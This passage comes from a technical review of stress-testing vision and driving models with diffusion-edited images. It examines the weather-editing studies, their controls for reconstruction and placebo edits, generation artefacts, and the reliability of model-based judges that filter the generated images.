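Running all 52 conditions would have taken too long, so Baresi and colleagues picked nine. They trained a variational autoencoder on the driving systems' training images and measured how badly it rebuilt pictures of each condition to estimate how unfamiliar the condition was. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the most familiar, followed by autumn, desert and winter scenes, then dust storms, forest and night. Four lane-keeping systems then drove through each condition in all three versions, making 108 simulations. Three of the systems, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The fourth is a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly.

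The cars left the lane 519 times and had 81 collisions. Added up over the four systems, the 600 failures divide like this:

| Editing method | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

In the simulator's own conditions, the same systems failed 31 times. Baresi and colleagues conclude that their method found about 20 times as many failures, but this compares totals. Each system drove 27 simulations with generated scenery, and the simulator has only a handful of built-in conditions, so the difference per simulation is probably much smaller. The locations of the failures are better evidence that generated scenery reveals problems the simulator's own conditions miss. One system failed in 87.5 per cent of the track's sectors with generated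 scenery, while none failed in more than 17.5 per cent in the simulator's own conditions.

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing. In a second survey, participants rated accepted pictures from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). Both kinds of inpainting scored clearly higher than instruction editing, and refinement scored slightly higher than plain inpainting.

Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic pictures may have misled the driving systems, or that instruction editing may have produced conditions further from the training data. The autoencoder's error supports the second explanation for the least familiar conditions, where it was 0.218 for instruction editing and only 0.078 and 0.082 for the other methods. But an autoencoder reconstructs any unusual picture badly, whether or not it is realistic, so the error can't distinguish between the two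 explanations. In the familiar conditions, the three methods had almost the same error (0.074, 0.067 and 0.070), yet instruction editing still caused the most failures. Something other than distance from the training data must be involved there, and the unrealistic pictures are an obvious candidate.

The inpainted pictures may be too easy. Inpainting puts a daylight road in a dark landscape, whereas on a real night the road is dark too. Instruction editing is the only one of the three methods that freely changes the road surface, which a lane-keeping system mostly relies on. Some of the 411 failures under instruction editing may therefore be real failures that inpainting could not reveal. People would have to inspect the frames just before each failure to find out how many, and the study reports no such check.

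After Baresi and colleagues trained the systems further on a mixture of original and generated images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35 per cent on average. They don't report how much of this improvement would have come from the extra training alone.

They also tried the method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with city traffic. There they tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Inpainting now had to preserve pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights as well as the road, and the program checked each class against the 0.9 threshold. In ten scenarios without edits, InterFuser caused no collisions and ran no red lights. With the new scenery, it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. Simulation time rose by 20 per cent because the CycleGAN had three larger pictures to edit at every step.

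The check could miss changes to red lights because it compares the areas that the segmentation network labels "traffic light", and this label is the same for red and green. If a red light faded or changed colour during editing, the image could still pass the check, and driving through the light would then be the correct response to the edited image.

### Editing labelled photographs

Other testers edit real photographs and measure how well a segmentation model labels each pixel. For *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) edited the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from 50 cities. They used CosXLEdit, a newer instruction editor than InstructPix2Pix, with commands such as "change the season to winter with snow". The edited images kept their original labels, and people removed any whose layout the edit had changed.

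They tested six models with the overlap score from the first section (shared area divided by combined area), averaged over all classes and multiplied by 100. The models averaged 78.8 on the original photographs. The table shows how many points they lost on the changed images.

| Edited condition | Pictures kept, of 500 | Loss, 3 convolutional networks | Loss, 3 transformers | Loss, all 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
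| Spring | 493 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Fog | 478 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Dawn | 500 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Rain | 495 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Autumn | 466 | 22.5 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| Night | 500 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| Sunshine | 500 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 23.2 |
| Snow | 488 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 37.0 |

Editing photographs to look sunny hurt the models more than adding night, rain or fog. This is surprising because Suryanto and colleagues write that the original Cityscapes photographs are sufficient training for clear, well-lit scenes. The editor may have added hard shadows that confuse the models, or it may have changed the pictures in ways unrelated to sunshine. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the team didn't pass any photographs through the editor without requesting a change. The ranking also doesn't hold for real photographs taken in bad conditions, where the six models averaged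 49 in snow and only 23 at night.

The labels are also less reliable than the high acceptance rates suggest. Each picture has about two million labelled pixels, and a person viewing the whole scene can't check them all. The rejected pictures included a pedestrian who had partly turned into mist, a road that had become a flower garden, and trees growing in the sky. Even a good edit can make a label meaningless. In snow, the score for "terrain", meaning grass and soil, fell from 64.8 to 5.4. Once snow covers the verge, a person may not be able to find the edge of the grass, so part of that drop comes from the labels rather than the model. The score for sky also fell, from 94.9 to 48.6, but this drop is harder to attribute to the labels because people can still recognise the sky in winter.

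### Holding an edit inside its mask

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) put more effort into keeping the labels correct in a more recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. They change the colour, material, size and position of objects, as well as the weather and style of whole pictures. Their two test sets contain everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC and COCO collections, not street scenes, though the same kinds of model also label roads.

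Suppose the edit is to make a bus red. The program inverts the photograph into noise and denoises it twice, once to rebuild the original and once to make the edit. It copies internal features from the first run into the second, which preserves the layout. However, the word "red" can still affect pixels beyond the edge of the bus. To limit this, the program uses the cross-attention between the words and each position in the picture. At every step, it computes

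L = (1 − average over the mask of A_edit / A_all)²

Here A_edit is the attention to the edited words and A_all is the attention to all the words in the prompt. L is smallest when the edited words have all the attention inside the mask of the bus. The program follows the gradient of L to adjust the latent, then restores the original outside the mask:

z ← M · z_edit + (1 − M) · z_photo

M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. ControlNet also receives the segmentation map to keep the edges of the bus in place. To resize or move an object, the program cuts it out, transforms it together with its label, and fills the gap by inpainting.

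A weather edit has to change the whole picture, so it can't use the formula for L. Whether the labels still match the picture then depends on the copied features and ControlNet, so the labels are least protected in the kind of edit that driving tests need most.

Yin and colleagues tested 13 models and included a reconstruction control, in which photographs pass through the diffusion model without an intended change. These are the average overlap scores:

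| Test images | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| New colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| New weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| New style | 76.2 | 35.6 |
| New material | 60.0 | 39.2 |

Reconstruction alone lowered scores by about one point, so it explains little of the larger losses, though an edit may still leave artefacts that a plain reconstruction doesn't. New materials, such as a wooden bus, did the most harm on the Pascal VOC pictures, but new weather and new styles did more harm on COCO. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that models are most vulnerable to new materials therefore holds only for Pascal VOC. Changes of size and position had a small effect, a loss of at most 3.5 points on either set.

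Changing the weather lowered these models' scores by 4 to 6 points beyond the effect of reconstruction, much less than snow or night did in *Cityscape-Adverse*. The photographs are easier, since each has an object that fills more than a fifth of the frame. Yin and colleagues also filtered the pictures heavily. They removed people and animals facing the camera, because the diffusion model often spoiled their faces. They then used another segmentation model to exclude suspicious pixels, those where its error was more than twice, or less than half, its usual value for the class. This removes badly drawn areas, but it can also remove well-drawn areas that are hard to label, so the reported drops in score may be too small.

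### Snow and the right steering angle

None of these methods changes how a car moves. To follow a bend of radius R at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. The tyres can provide at most μ · g, where μ is their grip on the surface and g is 9.8 m/s². At 50 km/h, a bend with a radius of 50 metres requires 3.9 m/s². On dry asphalt, with a typical grip of 0.8, the tyres can provide 7.8 m/s². On packed snow, with a grip of about 0.2, they can provide only 2.0 m/s², so no steering angle will hold the car in its lane unless it slows to about 36 km/h before the bend.

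Snow also changes the best path. Yang and Bos (2026) explain in *Tracking the Invisible* that drivers tend to follow the tracks of earlier vehicles, which can shift the centre of the lane and change its width. Ruts push the wheels sideways, which helps prevent skidding in a turn but changes the effect of a given steering angle. In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025) therefore train their lane-keeping system to cope with slipping.

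Adding snow to images of a simulated dry road can make a driving system look better or worse than it is. A system can pass the test while taking a bend at 50 km/h because the simulated road is still dry, although a real car would slide off in snow. If a system has learned to follow ruts in the snow half a metre from the middle of the lane, it gets a worse score even though it is driving correctly.

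Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain for this reason, but they kept "winter", and a diffusion model prompted for a winter scene will often generate snow. Their inpainting mask is also wrong for snowy scenes, because it keeps the lane markings visible and lets the generator paint over the posts beside the road. Snow often hides lane markings, and *SnowyLane* (2025) describes a system that finds the lane from the posts instead.

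### Spray, traffic and other sensors

Real weather also affects the camera and the air in front of it. Suryanto and colleagues did not include sensor noise or motion blur, and an editor that makes a road look wet may not add the spray behind a lorry. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) adds some of the missing physics to driving video. It puts snow only on upward-facing surfaces, makes wet ground darker and shinier, and keeps each flake on a continuous path from frame to frame.

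Ordinary simulators have similar gaps. Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, lists weather settings for the CARLA simulator. In these settings, cloud and rain affect only the colour camera, and wind doesn't push the car.

Editing the weather in the images doesn't change how other road users behave. In the CARLA tests, only InterFuser received the images showing a dust storm or night, while the surrounding traffic kept driving as it would on a clear day. Real drivers would slow down, leave larger gaps or brake unexpectedly, and these reactions are part of what makes bad weather dangerous.

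Edits also need to be consistent over time and across a car's several sensors. If an editor treats each frame separately, a tree can change shape as the car approaches it. *AutoMT* (2025) avoids this by editing a single picture and having a video model generate the frames that follow. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits the views from several cameras together so that they are consistent in three dimensions. *Apollo World* (2026), which generates whole driving scenes, extends this to lidar. In the rain it generates, the wet road reflects the laser beams away from the car, so few return to the sensor.

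Baresi and colleagues gave all three of InterFuser's cameras the same new scenery but left the lidar data unchanged. They argue that the images and lidar data still agree because the edits don't move any objects. This is reasonable for a change of landscape, but real dust scatters laser light. In the dust storm, InterFuser received murky images along with distances measured in clear air, which may have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

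## When a model fails on a generated image, is the image at fault?

In the driving tests, the less realistic edits caused the most failures, and the results didn't show whether the scenery was hard or the pictures were bad. Any failure on a generated image raises the same doubt. Suppose a tester takes a photograph of a husky on grass and asks an editor for snow, and the classifier's answer changes from "husky" to "wolf". There are three possible causes:

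- The snow itself, which is the intended change. The classifier may rely on the background and associate snow with wolves.
- An unintended change of content. The editor may have given the dog a longer muzzle, for example. A photographer could have taken this picture, but the tester didn't ask for it.
- An artefact of generation, such as fur with the wrong fine texture.

In all three cases, a person may still see a husky. If so, the image is valid, its label is correct, and the failure counts as genuine. But only a failure caused by the snow predicts failures in real snow.

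Unintended changes can be hard to spot in a good-looking image. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compares three text-guided methods for editing cross-sectional retinal scans. All three produced high-quality scans and made the requested change about equally well, but some also altered subtle features that identify a person's eye. Stronger edits preserved these features less well, and scores for realism and edit success didn't reliably reveal these changes.

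One safeguard is to check which parts of the image an edit changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to mark the region an edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This would catch an editing model that reshaped a dog while repainting the wall behind it. It helps little with edits such as adding snow, which should change most of the image.

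### Artefacts that people don't notice

People can find many unintended changes of content by comparing the two pictures closely. Artefacts are harder to find because a neural network can pick up patterns that people don't see. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers only to separate photographs from diffusion images. For ImageNet, they trained on 100,000 images of each kind and tested on 50,000 of each. For the small CIFAR-10 pictures, they trained on 50,000 of each kind and tested on 10,000 of each. The table shows the percentage of test images each classifier sorted correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

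| Photographs | Diffusion model | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | U-ViT | 99.9% | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 96.3% | 98.4% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | U-ViT-H/2 | 99.95% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | EDM2-XXL | 99.7% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

As a check, the researchers gave the classifiers two sets of images from the same generator, and accuracy fell to 50 to 51 per cent. When they cropped the 256-pixel images to the central 16 by 16 pixels, a ResNet-50 still sorted 99.8 per cent of them correctly, so the traces weren't confined to badly drawn hands or outlines.

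Another test split the images by frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, such as a sky fading towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail such as fur. The ResNet-50 had trouble only when the images were reduced to their lowest frequencies.

In a user study, people could only guess whether an image came from U-ViT-H/2 or from DiT, another diffusion model of similar quality, while the ResNet-50 got 99.7 per cent right.

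File handling can inflate results like these. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that real and generated images need comparable content, encoding and processing histories, since a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise photographs by their compression. But compression is less likely to explain the separation of U-ViT images from DiT images, because both sets are generated.

Newer generators still leave detectable traces. In *GenSyn10* (2026), several classifiers separated real from generated CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly when they had trained on images from the same generators. Every classifier did worse on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator not used in training.

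These classifiers were trained to detect traces of generation, whereas the system under test was trained to recognise objects, so none of this establishes that an artefact would make that system mistake a husky for a wolf. A study by You and colleagues came closer to the tester's situation by using networks trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They left each network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. With a network called MAE, this method distinguished ImageNet photographs from U-ViT images 92 per cent of the time, but CIFAR-10 photographs from EDM images only 65 per cent of the time. A network trained without generated images can therefore respond to them differently, but that difference need not change which object it recognises.

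### Visible faults and missing texture

People can see some artefacts if they know what to look for. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted those in pictures of people into five categories:

- anatomical implausibilities, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck;
- stylistic artefacts, such as waxy skin, or smudges where two parts of the picture meet;
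- functional implausibilities, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket;
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions;
- sociocultural implausibilities, such as swimwear at a funeral.

The last category doesn't fit vision testing well, since a camera could photograph someone wearing swimwear at a real funeral. Smudged outlines and wrong shadows are more obvious risks for a pedestrian detector.

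In an online experiment, tens of thousands of people judged 450 generated images and 149 photographs. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the photographs, not counting images that more than 90 per cent of people got right. Anatomical, stylistic and functional faults each appeared in nearly a third of the 218 generated images that fooled people most often. So a picture that a rater accepts as real may still contain a visible artefact. The 450 images were also the most convincing of more than 3,000, so a tester who generates thousands of images automatically will probably get more obvious faults.

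Texture is a more general weakness. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets with 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each set had 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classified 73.0 per cent of real test photographs correctly. With only the class name as a prompt, one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) got 45.5 per cent right, and one trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025) got 9.9 per cent, although newer models follow prompts better and produce more polished pictures.

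To find out what was wrong with the images, the researchers trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove texture, and others limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The generated images were much closer to real ones as training material when the classifiers could use only shape. They also did better with low frequencies than with high ones. More detailed prompts improved the shapes but hardly helped with the texture.

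Some of the damage occurs before any image is generated. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a classifier on the results. Its accuracy on real photographs fell only from 73.0 to 70.5 per cent, but from 51.6 to 37.6 per cent when it could use only high frequencies.

When prompted with class names, many of the newer models also produced images that were much less varied than real photographs. The object was often in the centre, with a plain or blurred background.

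All these losses measure harm to training. We can only infer that the same defects mislead a classifier during a test, and one of the paper's results counts against that inference. Classifiers trained on real photographs did well on the generated images, probably in part because those images were so typical. Wrong texture evidently doesn't matter much if the object is large and clear. It may matter more for a faint pedestrian in fog, where a detector has few other cues, but the study didn't test that.

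### LANCE and its reconstruction control

A tester can measure the effect of generation with a reconstruction control. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, included such a control in an early test of ImageNet classifiers. Their method edits a photograph by editing its caption:

1. BLIP-2 describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model, LLaMA-7B, changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture (a painting instead of a photograph, say). The researchers had trained it on about 600 caption edits written by GPT-3.5.
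3. A filter removes edits that affect the label, and edits whose new words mean almost the same as the old ones.
4. The program inverts the photograph into noise.
5. Stable Diffusion generates a new image from that noise and the edited caption, copying attention maps from the original to preserve its layout. Larger edits need less copying, so the program tries several amounts.
6. A second filter uses CLIP to check that the image changed in the same way as the caption.

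Ordinary inversion doesn't return exactly to the photograph, because strong guidance pushes the image off course. LANCE corrects this by adjusting the vector for the empty prompt, ∅_k, separately at each step k to minimise

‖z_(k−1) − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

Here z_(k−1) is the latent the program recorded while turning the photograph into noise, ẑ_k is the current latent on the way back, c is the original caption, and S is one denoising step. A small value means the image is back on the path to the photograph.

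For the last filter, let x and x′ be the original and edited images, c and c′ their captions, and E_I and E_T CLIP's encoders for images and text. The filter depends on

cos(E_I(x′) − E_I(x), E_T(c′) − E_T(c))

CLIP directional similarity is close to 1 if the change in the image and the change in the caption point in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space.

Prabhu and colleagues obtained 781 edited images from photographs in 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. For comparison, they made another set by replacing a random word in each caption. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers.

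| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructions, no edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random-word edits | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while the LANCE edits lowered it by between 4.2 and 8.0. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the generation process didn't cause the drop. Equal averages can hide some changes, though, because a classifier may start getting one image wrong and another right.

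Unintended changes are a more serious problem for this conclusion. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible in 95 per cent of cases, though 50 images are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the original label no longer fitted the other 5 per cent, ResNet-50 would have been marked wrong for classifying those images correctly. It would normally have got about four fifths of them right, so wrong labels alone could account for 4 points of its 5.8-point drop in accuracy. They could account for ConvNeXt's entire drop.

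The edited captions sometimes caused the mismatch. For the class "space bar", changing "typewriter" to "stapler" in the caption removed the space bar along with the typewriter. Other edits changed more than the caption specified. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also led the generator to make the person muscular and change their apparent gender.

Background edits affected the classifiers most. They also scored lowest for making the requested change (3.3 out of 5), because the editor sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture.

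### What a reconstruction can't measure

In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of real photographs, 78 per cent of their reconstructions and 60 per cent of images edited to show snow. The two-point drop from photographs to reconstructions comes from the pipeline, since the tester asked for no change. The further 18-point drop may be due partly to snow and partly to artefacts that appear only when the prompt changes.

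LANCE's method makes such artefacts likely. The program adjusts the empty prompt so that the original caption reproduces the photograph, but it doesn't fit that adjustment to any other caption. When the caption changes, the generator has to combine attention maps from the old scene with a description of a new one, and fill in whatever was hidden before. The Fréchet distance from the original photographs was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edits. Much of that difference is the intended change, but it also means that the control tested the generator on a much easier task.

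A placebo edit is a stricter control. It changes about as much of the picture as the real edit, with the same generator and settings, but shouldn't affect the answer. For the husky, the tester could replace the grass with gravel. If accuracy on the gravel images were 70 per cent, another invented number, repainting the background would account for 8 of the 18 points and snow for the other 10.

This subtraction assumes that the effects add up. But if snow covers part of the dog, for instance, an artefact that was harmless on gravel could make the classifier fail. The placebo may also affect the classifier more than the tester expects. Prabhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 was very sensitive to the background colour in pictures of howler monkeys, so a new wall colour would be a poor placebo for those pictures. Using several placebos reduces the risk.

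The random-word edits in LANCE serve as an approximate control, since they were almost as far from the originals (51.6) as the main edits were. ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them, compared with 5.8 on the main edits, so editing in general explains little of its loss. CLIP lost 6.1 points on the random edits and 8.0 on the main ones, so most of its loss doesn't depend on LANCE's choice of edit. However, a random word can easily be one that matters. The extra difficulty of the main edits also largely disappears if a classifier only needs to have the right class among its top five answers. By that measure, ResNet-50 scored 92.3 per cent on the random edits and 93.0 per cent on the main edits.

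### Controls in recent tests

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, includes both kinds of comparison. It examines whether a vision-language model's explanation mentions the objects that affected its answer. Qwen-Image-Edit removes one object from a photograph, and the model judges a sentence about the picture before and after the edit. For the control, the editor receives 500 of the photographs with an instruction to preserve their content.

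The tested model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed its answer on 3.6 per cent of images with an edit meant to change nothing and on 9.4 per cent of those with an object removed. When it reasoned in writing before answering, the rates were 8.0 and 13.8 per cent. The paper reasonably concludes that editing artefacts alone don't explain the effect of removing objects. But a tester without this control would have attributed every changed answer to the missing object. The control edits changed more than a third as many answers as removing an object did, and more than half as many when the model reasoned in writing.

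The study also separates objects relevant to the sentence from irrelevant ones, and removing an irrelevant object serves as a control. This table shows the average shift in the model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different distribution).

| Edit | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No change requested | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Irrelevant object removed | 0.053 | 0.119 |
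| Relevant object removed | 0.122 | 0.178 |

Removing an irrelevant object had more effect than asking for no change, which is consistent with real edits leaving artefacts that reconstructions lack. This isn't proof, because the rows cover different numbers of images and a small language model classified which objects were relevant. Still, using only a reconstruction control would probably have underestimated the effect of editing.

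Other recent tests have simpler controls. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, includes a reconstruction check. Reconstruction barely changed a classifier's raw scores, but it didn't preserve small text in the images. Yin and colleagues' segmentation benchmark also has a reconstruction control.

*CNS-Bench* compares images that show snow or an artistic style with generated images that don't. This baseline matters because a ResNet-50 recognised only 68 per cent of plain Stable Diffusion images, or 74 per cent when the generator had learned a new word for each class. If errors increase as the benchmark's snow thickens, they may not be due to snow alone, because unintended changes can also increase with the strength of an edit, as they did in the retinal scans. The paper acknowledges that the intended change isn't always the only cause of a failure.

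*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) also uses images generated from prompts with only the class name as a control, and concludes that being synthetic doesn't explain the lower accuracy on its harder images. But a plain prompt may not produce the artefacts that an unusual one does, so this control, like a reconstruction, doesn't rule out those artefacts as a cause.

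Of these five works from 2025 and 2026, only *Counterfactual Tests* separates changes that should matter from changes that shouldn't. *Cityscape-Adverse*, the 2024 benchmark of edited street scenes, has no control for either kind of change.

### Another generator, then a camera

Repeating a test with another generator can rule out some artefacts. If the classifier calls the husky a "wolf" in one generator's snow but not in another's, the snow is probably not the whole explanation. But the generators need to be quite different. You et al. found that classifiers had trouble telling images from the smallest and largest EDM2 models apart, with accuracies between 57 and 75 per cent, so a bigger version of the same model probably leaves similar traces.

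Unrelated generators can share a defect. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed photographs through the encoders and decoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux, and all three damaged fine detail to almost the same extent. When the images kept only their high frequencies, accuracy fell to between 37.1 and 37.7 per cent for each. If a vision model fails on images from all three generators, missing texture could still be the cause.

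The tester should also ask both generators for the same picture. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a vision-language model captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and four current generators produced images from those captions. A tester could do the same with photographs of huskies and then add "in snow" to every caption. Captions leave out a lot, so the pictures would match only roughly.

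Real photographs have no generation artefacts, and testers have reproduced some failures on images from the web. But web photographs of dogs in snow differ from other dog photographs in more than the snow, such as in breed and distance from the camera. Staged photographs, such as Vendrow and colleagues' pictures of a real plate, are better evidence because the photographer can change one thing at a time. A tester could photograph the same husky in the same garden before and after snowfall, but could not stage a pedestrian stepping in front of a car in thick fog.

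## Can vision-language models tell which generated images are valid?

A tester with 10,000 generated images has to throw out the ones that don't work as tests. Having people look at every image would use up much of the time that generation saves, so many testers use a learned judge, a trained model that decides which images to keep. Some judges do one narrow job, like the segmentation network that compared road areas in the driving study, and others are vision-language models (VLMs).

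For the street photograph edited to show fog, a tester could ask a VLM:

- Does the picture look real?
- Does it show fog?
- Can a person still find the pedestrian that the label describes?

Suppose an image editor is asked to add fog to a street photograph labelled as containing a pedestrian. If it adds convincing fog but removes the pedestrian, the image no longer matches its label. If it lays a flat grey filter over the photograph, the pedestrian may remain but the image may look fake. If it changes nothing, the image looks real and matches its label, but it doesn't test the detector in fog. A judge's "yes" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows whether the judge was assessing realism, the label or the fog.

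### Counting a judge's mistakes

The judge's false acceptance rate is the share of bad images that it keeps, and its false rejection rate is the share of good images that it discards. False acceptances put wrong labels into the test set. False rejections waste images and, as with the CLIP filter described earlier, may remove the hardest valid tests.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* uses the object detector OWL-ViT to filter generated images and compares its results with human judgements. The method adds unusual details to a prompt over three rounds, such as placing a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup. It discards any image in which the detector can't find the labelled object, then keeps the remaining image that is hardest for a classifier. Seven people checked 699 unfiltered images. The detector's results matched theirs on 521, but it passed 79 images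 that lacked the object and rejected 99 that contained it.

The paper also reports a figure of 84 per cent, which it calls recall in the text and precision in a caption. Recall can't be right, because the detector would then have rejected only one of some 80 images without the object. If 84 per cent is the precision, meaning the share of accepted images that contain the object, the full counts are roughly these:

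| | People: object present | People: object absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepted | 415 | 79 | 494 |
| Detector rejected | 99 | 106 | 205 |
| Total | 514 | 185 | 699 |

The filter wrongly accepted 79 of the 185 images without the object (43 per cent) and wrongly rejected 99 of the 514 images with it (19 per cent). Filtering reduced the share of images without the object from 26 to 16 per cent.

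Choosing the hardest image can raise that share again. Suppose five versions of an image pass the detector and each has a 16 per cent chance of lacking the object. If those chances are independent, at least one version will lack it 58 per cent of the time. That version will often be chosen as the hardest, because the classifier can't recognise an object that isn't there. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the roughly 45-point drop in accuracy that the paper reports.

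Agreement on 521 of 699 images is 75 per cent, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 74 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if both sides kept their overall acceptance rates but ignored the images. p_o is 0.745 and p_e is 0.597, so κ is 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

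### A jury of three models

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used VLMs to judge weather edits of driving photographs. They took 40 clear-day images from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in good and bad conditions, and added fog, rain, snow or night to each. Two of their six editing methods, imgaug and albumentations, are libraries of fixed rules that add noise, reduce contrast or darken the picture. The other four are generative editors: Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Black Forest Labs' Flux Kontext.

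The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw the original beside the edited image and answered "true" only if the condition looked realistic and the rest of the scene was the same, apart from anything the weather would naturally hide. One answer therefore covered all three questions. The acceptance rate is the average over all images and judges.

The researchers also measured how close the edited images were to real photographs of the same condition. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers x. For each condition k, they calculated the mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k of those numbers over real photographs, and then the distance

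d_k(x) = √((x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (x − μ_k))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, in which a difference counts for more if real photographs rarely vary in that direction. They then subtracted the distance to all the bad-weather photographs taken together, so that features common to most street scenes would largely cancel out. A lower result means the image is closer to real examples of its condition.

| Editing method | Accepted, all judges | Accepted, Claude and GPT-4o | Accepted, Gemini judge | CLIP distance |
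|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.8% | 99.7% | 85.0% | 53.7 |
| Gemini | 90.2% | 98.1% | 74.4% | 57.8 |
| OpenAI | 85.8% | 97.5% | 62.5% | 46.5 |
| Flux | 62.6% | 74.8% | 38.1% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 38.9% | 1.3% | 201.5 |
| albumentations | 24.2% | 35.6% | 1.3% | 299.6 |

The generative editors did much better than the rule-based libraries on both the jury's verdicts and the CLIP distance. The libraries came close only on fog, where the jury accepted 62 to 64 per cent of their images. But the distance can be badly misleading for individual images. Lower distances are supposed to indicate better images, yet some night scenes that Flux made almost black had distances of 92 to 142, and all three judges rejected them. Night scenes with visible streetlights, which all the judges accepted, had distances of 337 to 406.

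Three models accepted Qwen's edits 94.8 per cent of the time, but no people rated any of these images, so the study can't establish how many of the edits were valid. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank editing methods.

The judges also rejected some real photographs. They accepted all the real night scenes and 99.2 per cent of the fog, but only 93.3 per cent of the rain and 91.7 per cent of the snow. They accepted 92.5 per cent of the snow scenes made by Qwen and by Flux, slightly more than of the real ones. Ruck and colleagues suggest that some real snow was too light or patchy to be obvious, while the editing models may have added more snow. If so, a tester who filters images with these judges will discard some images of mild weather, in which a car also has to work.

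The comparison with real photographs isn't quite fair, because the judges saw each photograph alone and were asked only whether it showed the condition. For the edited images, they were told that the picture was an "augmentation" and were also asked about changes to the scene. The Gemini judge accepted 99.4 per cent of the real photographs and 43.8 per cent of the edited images, a much bigger gap than for the other two judges. It may be better at spotting faulty edits, or it may be stricter with any picture described as edited.

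On edited images, kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. On real photographs it was only 0.13 to 0.33. Ruck and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judges have different standards, but kappa is often low when both judges accept nearly everything. GPT-4o rejected 13 of the 160 real photographs and Gemini rejected one, so their kappa was 0.13 even though they agreed on 148.

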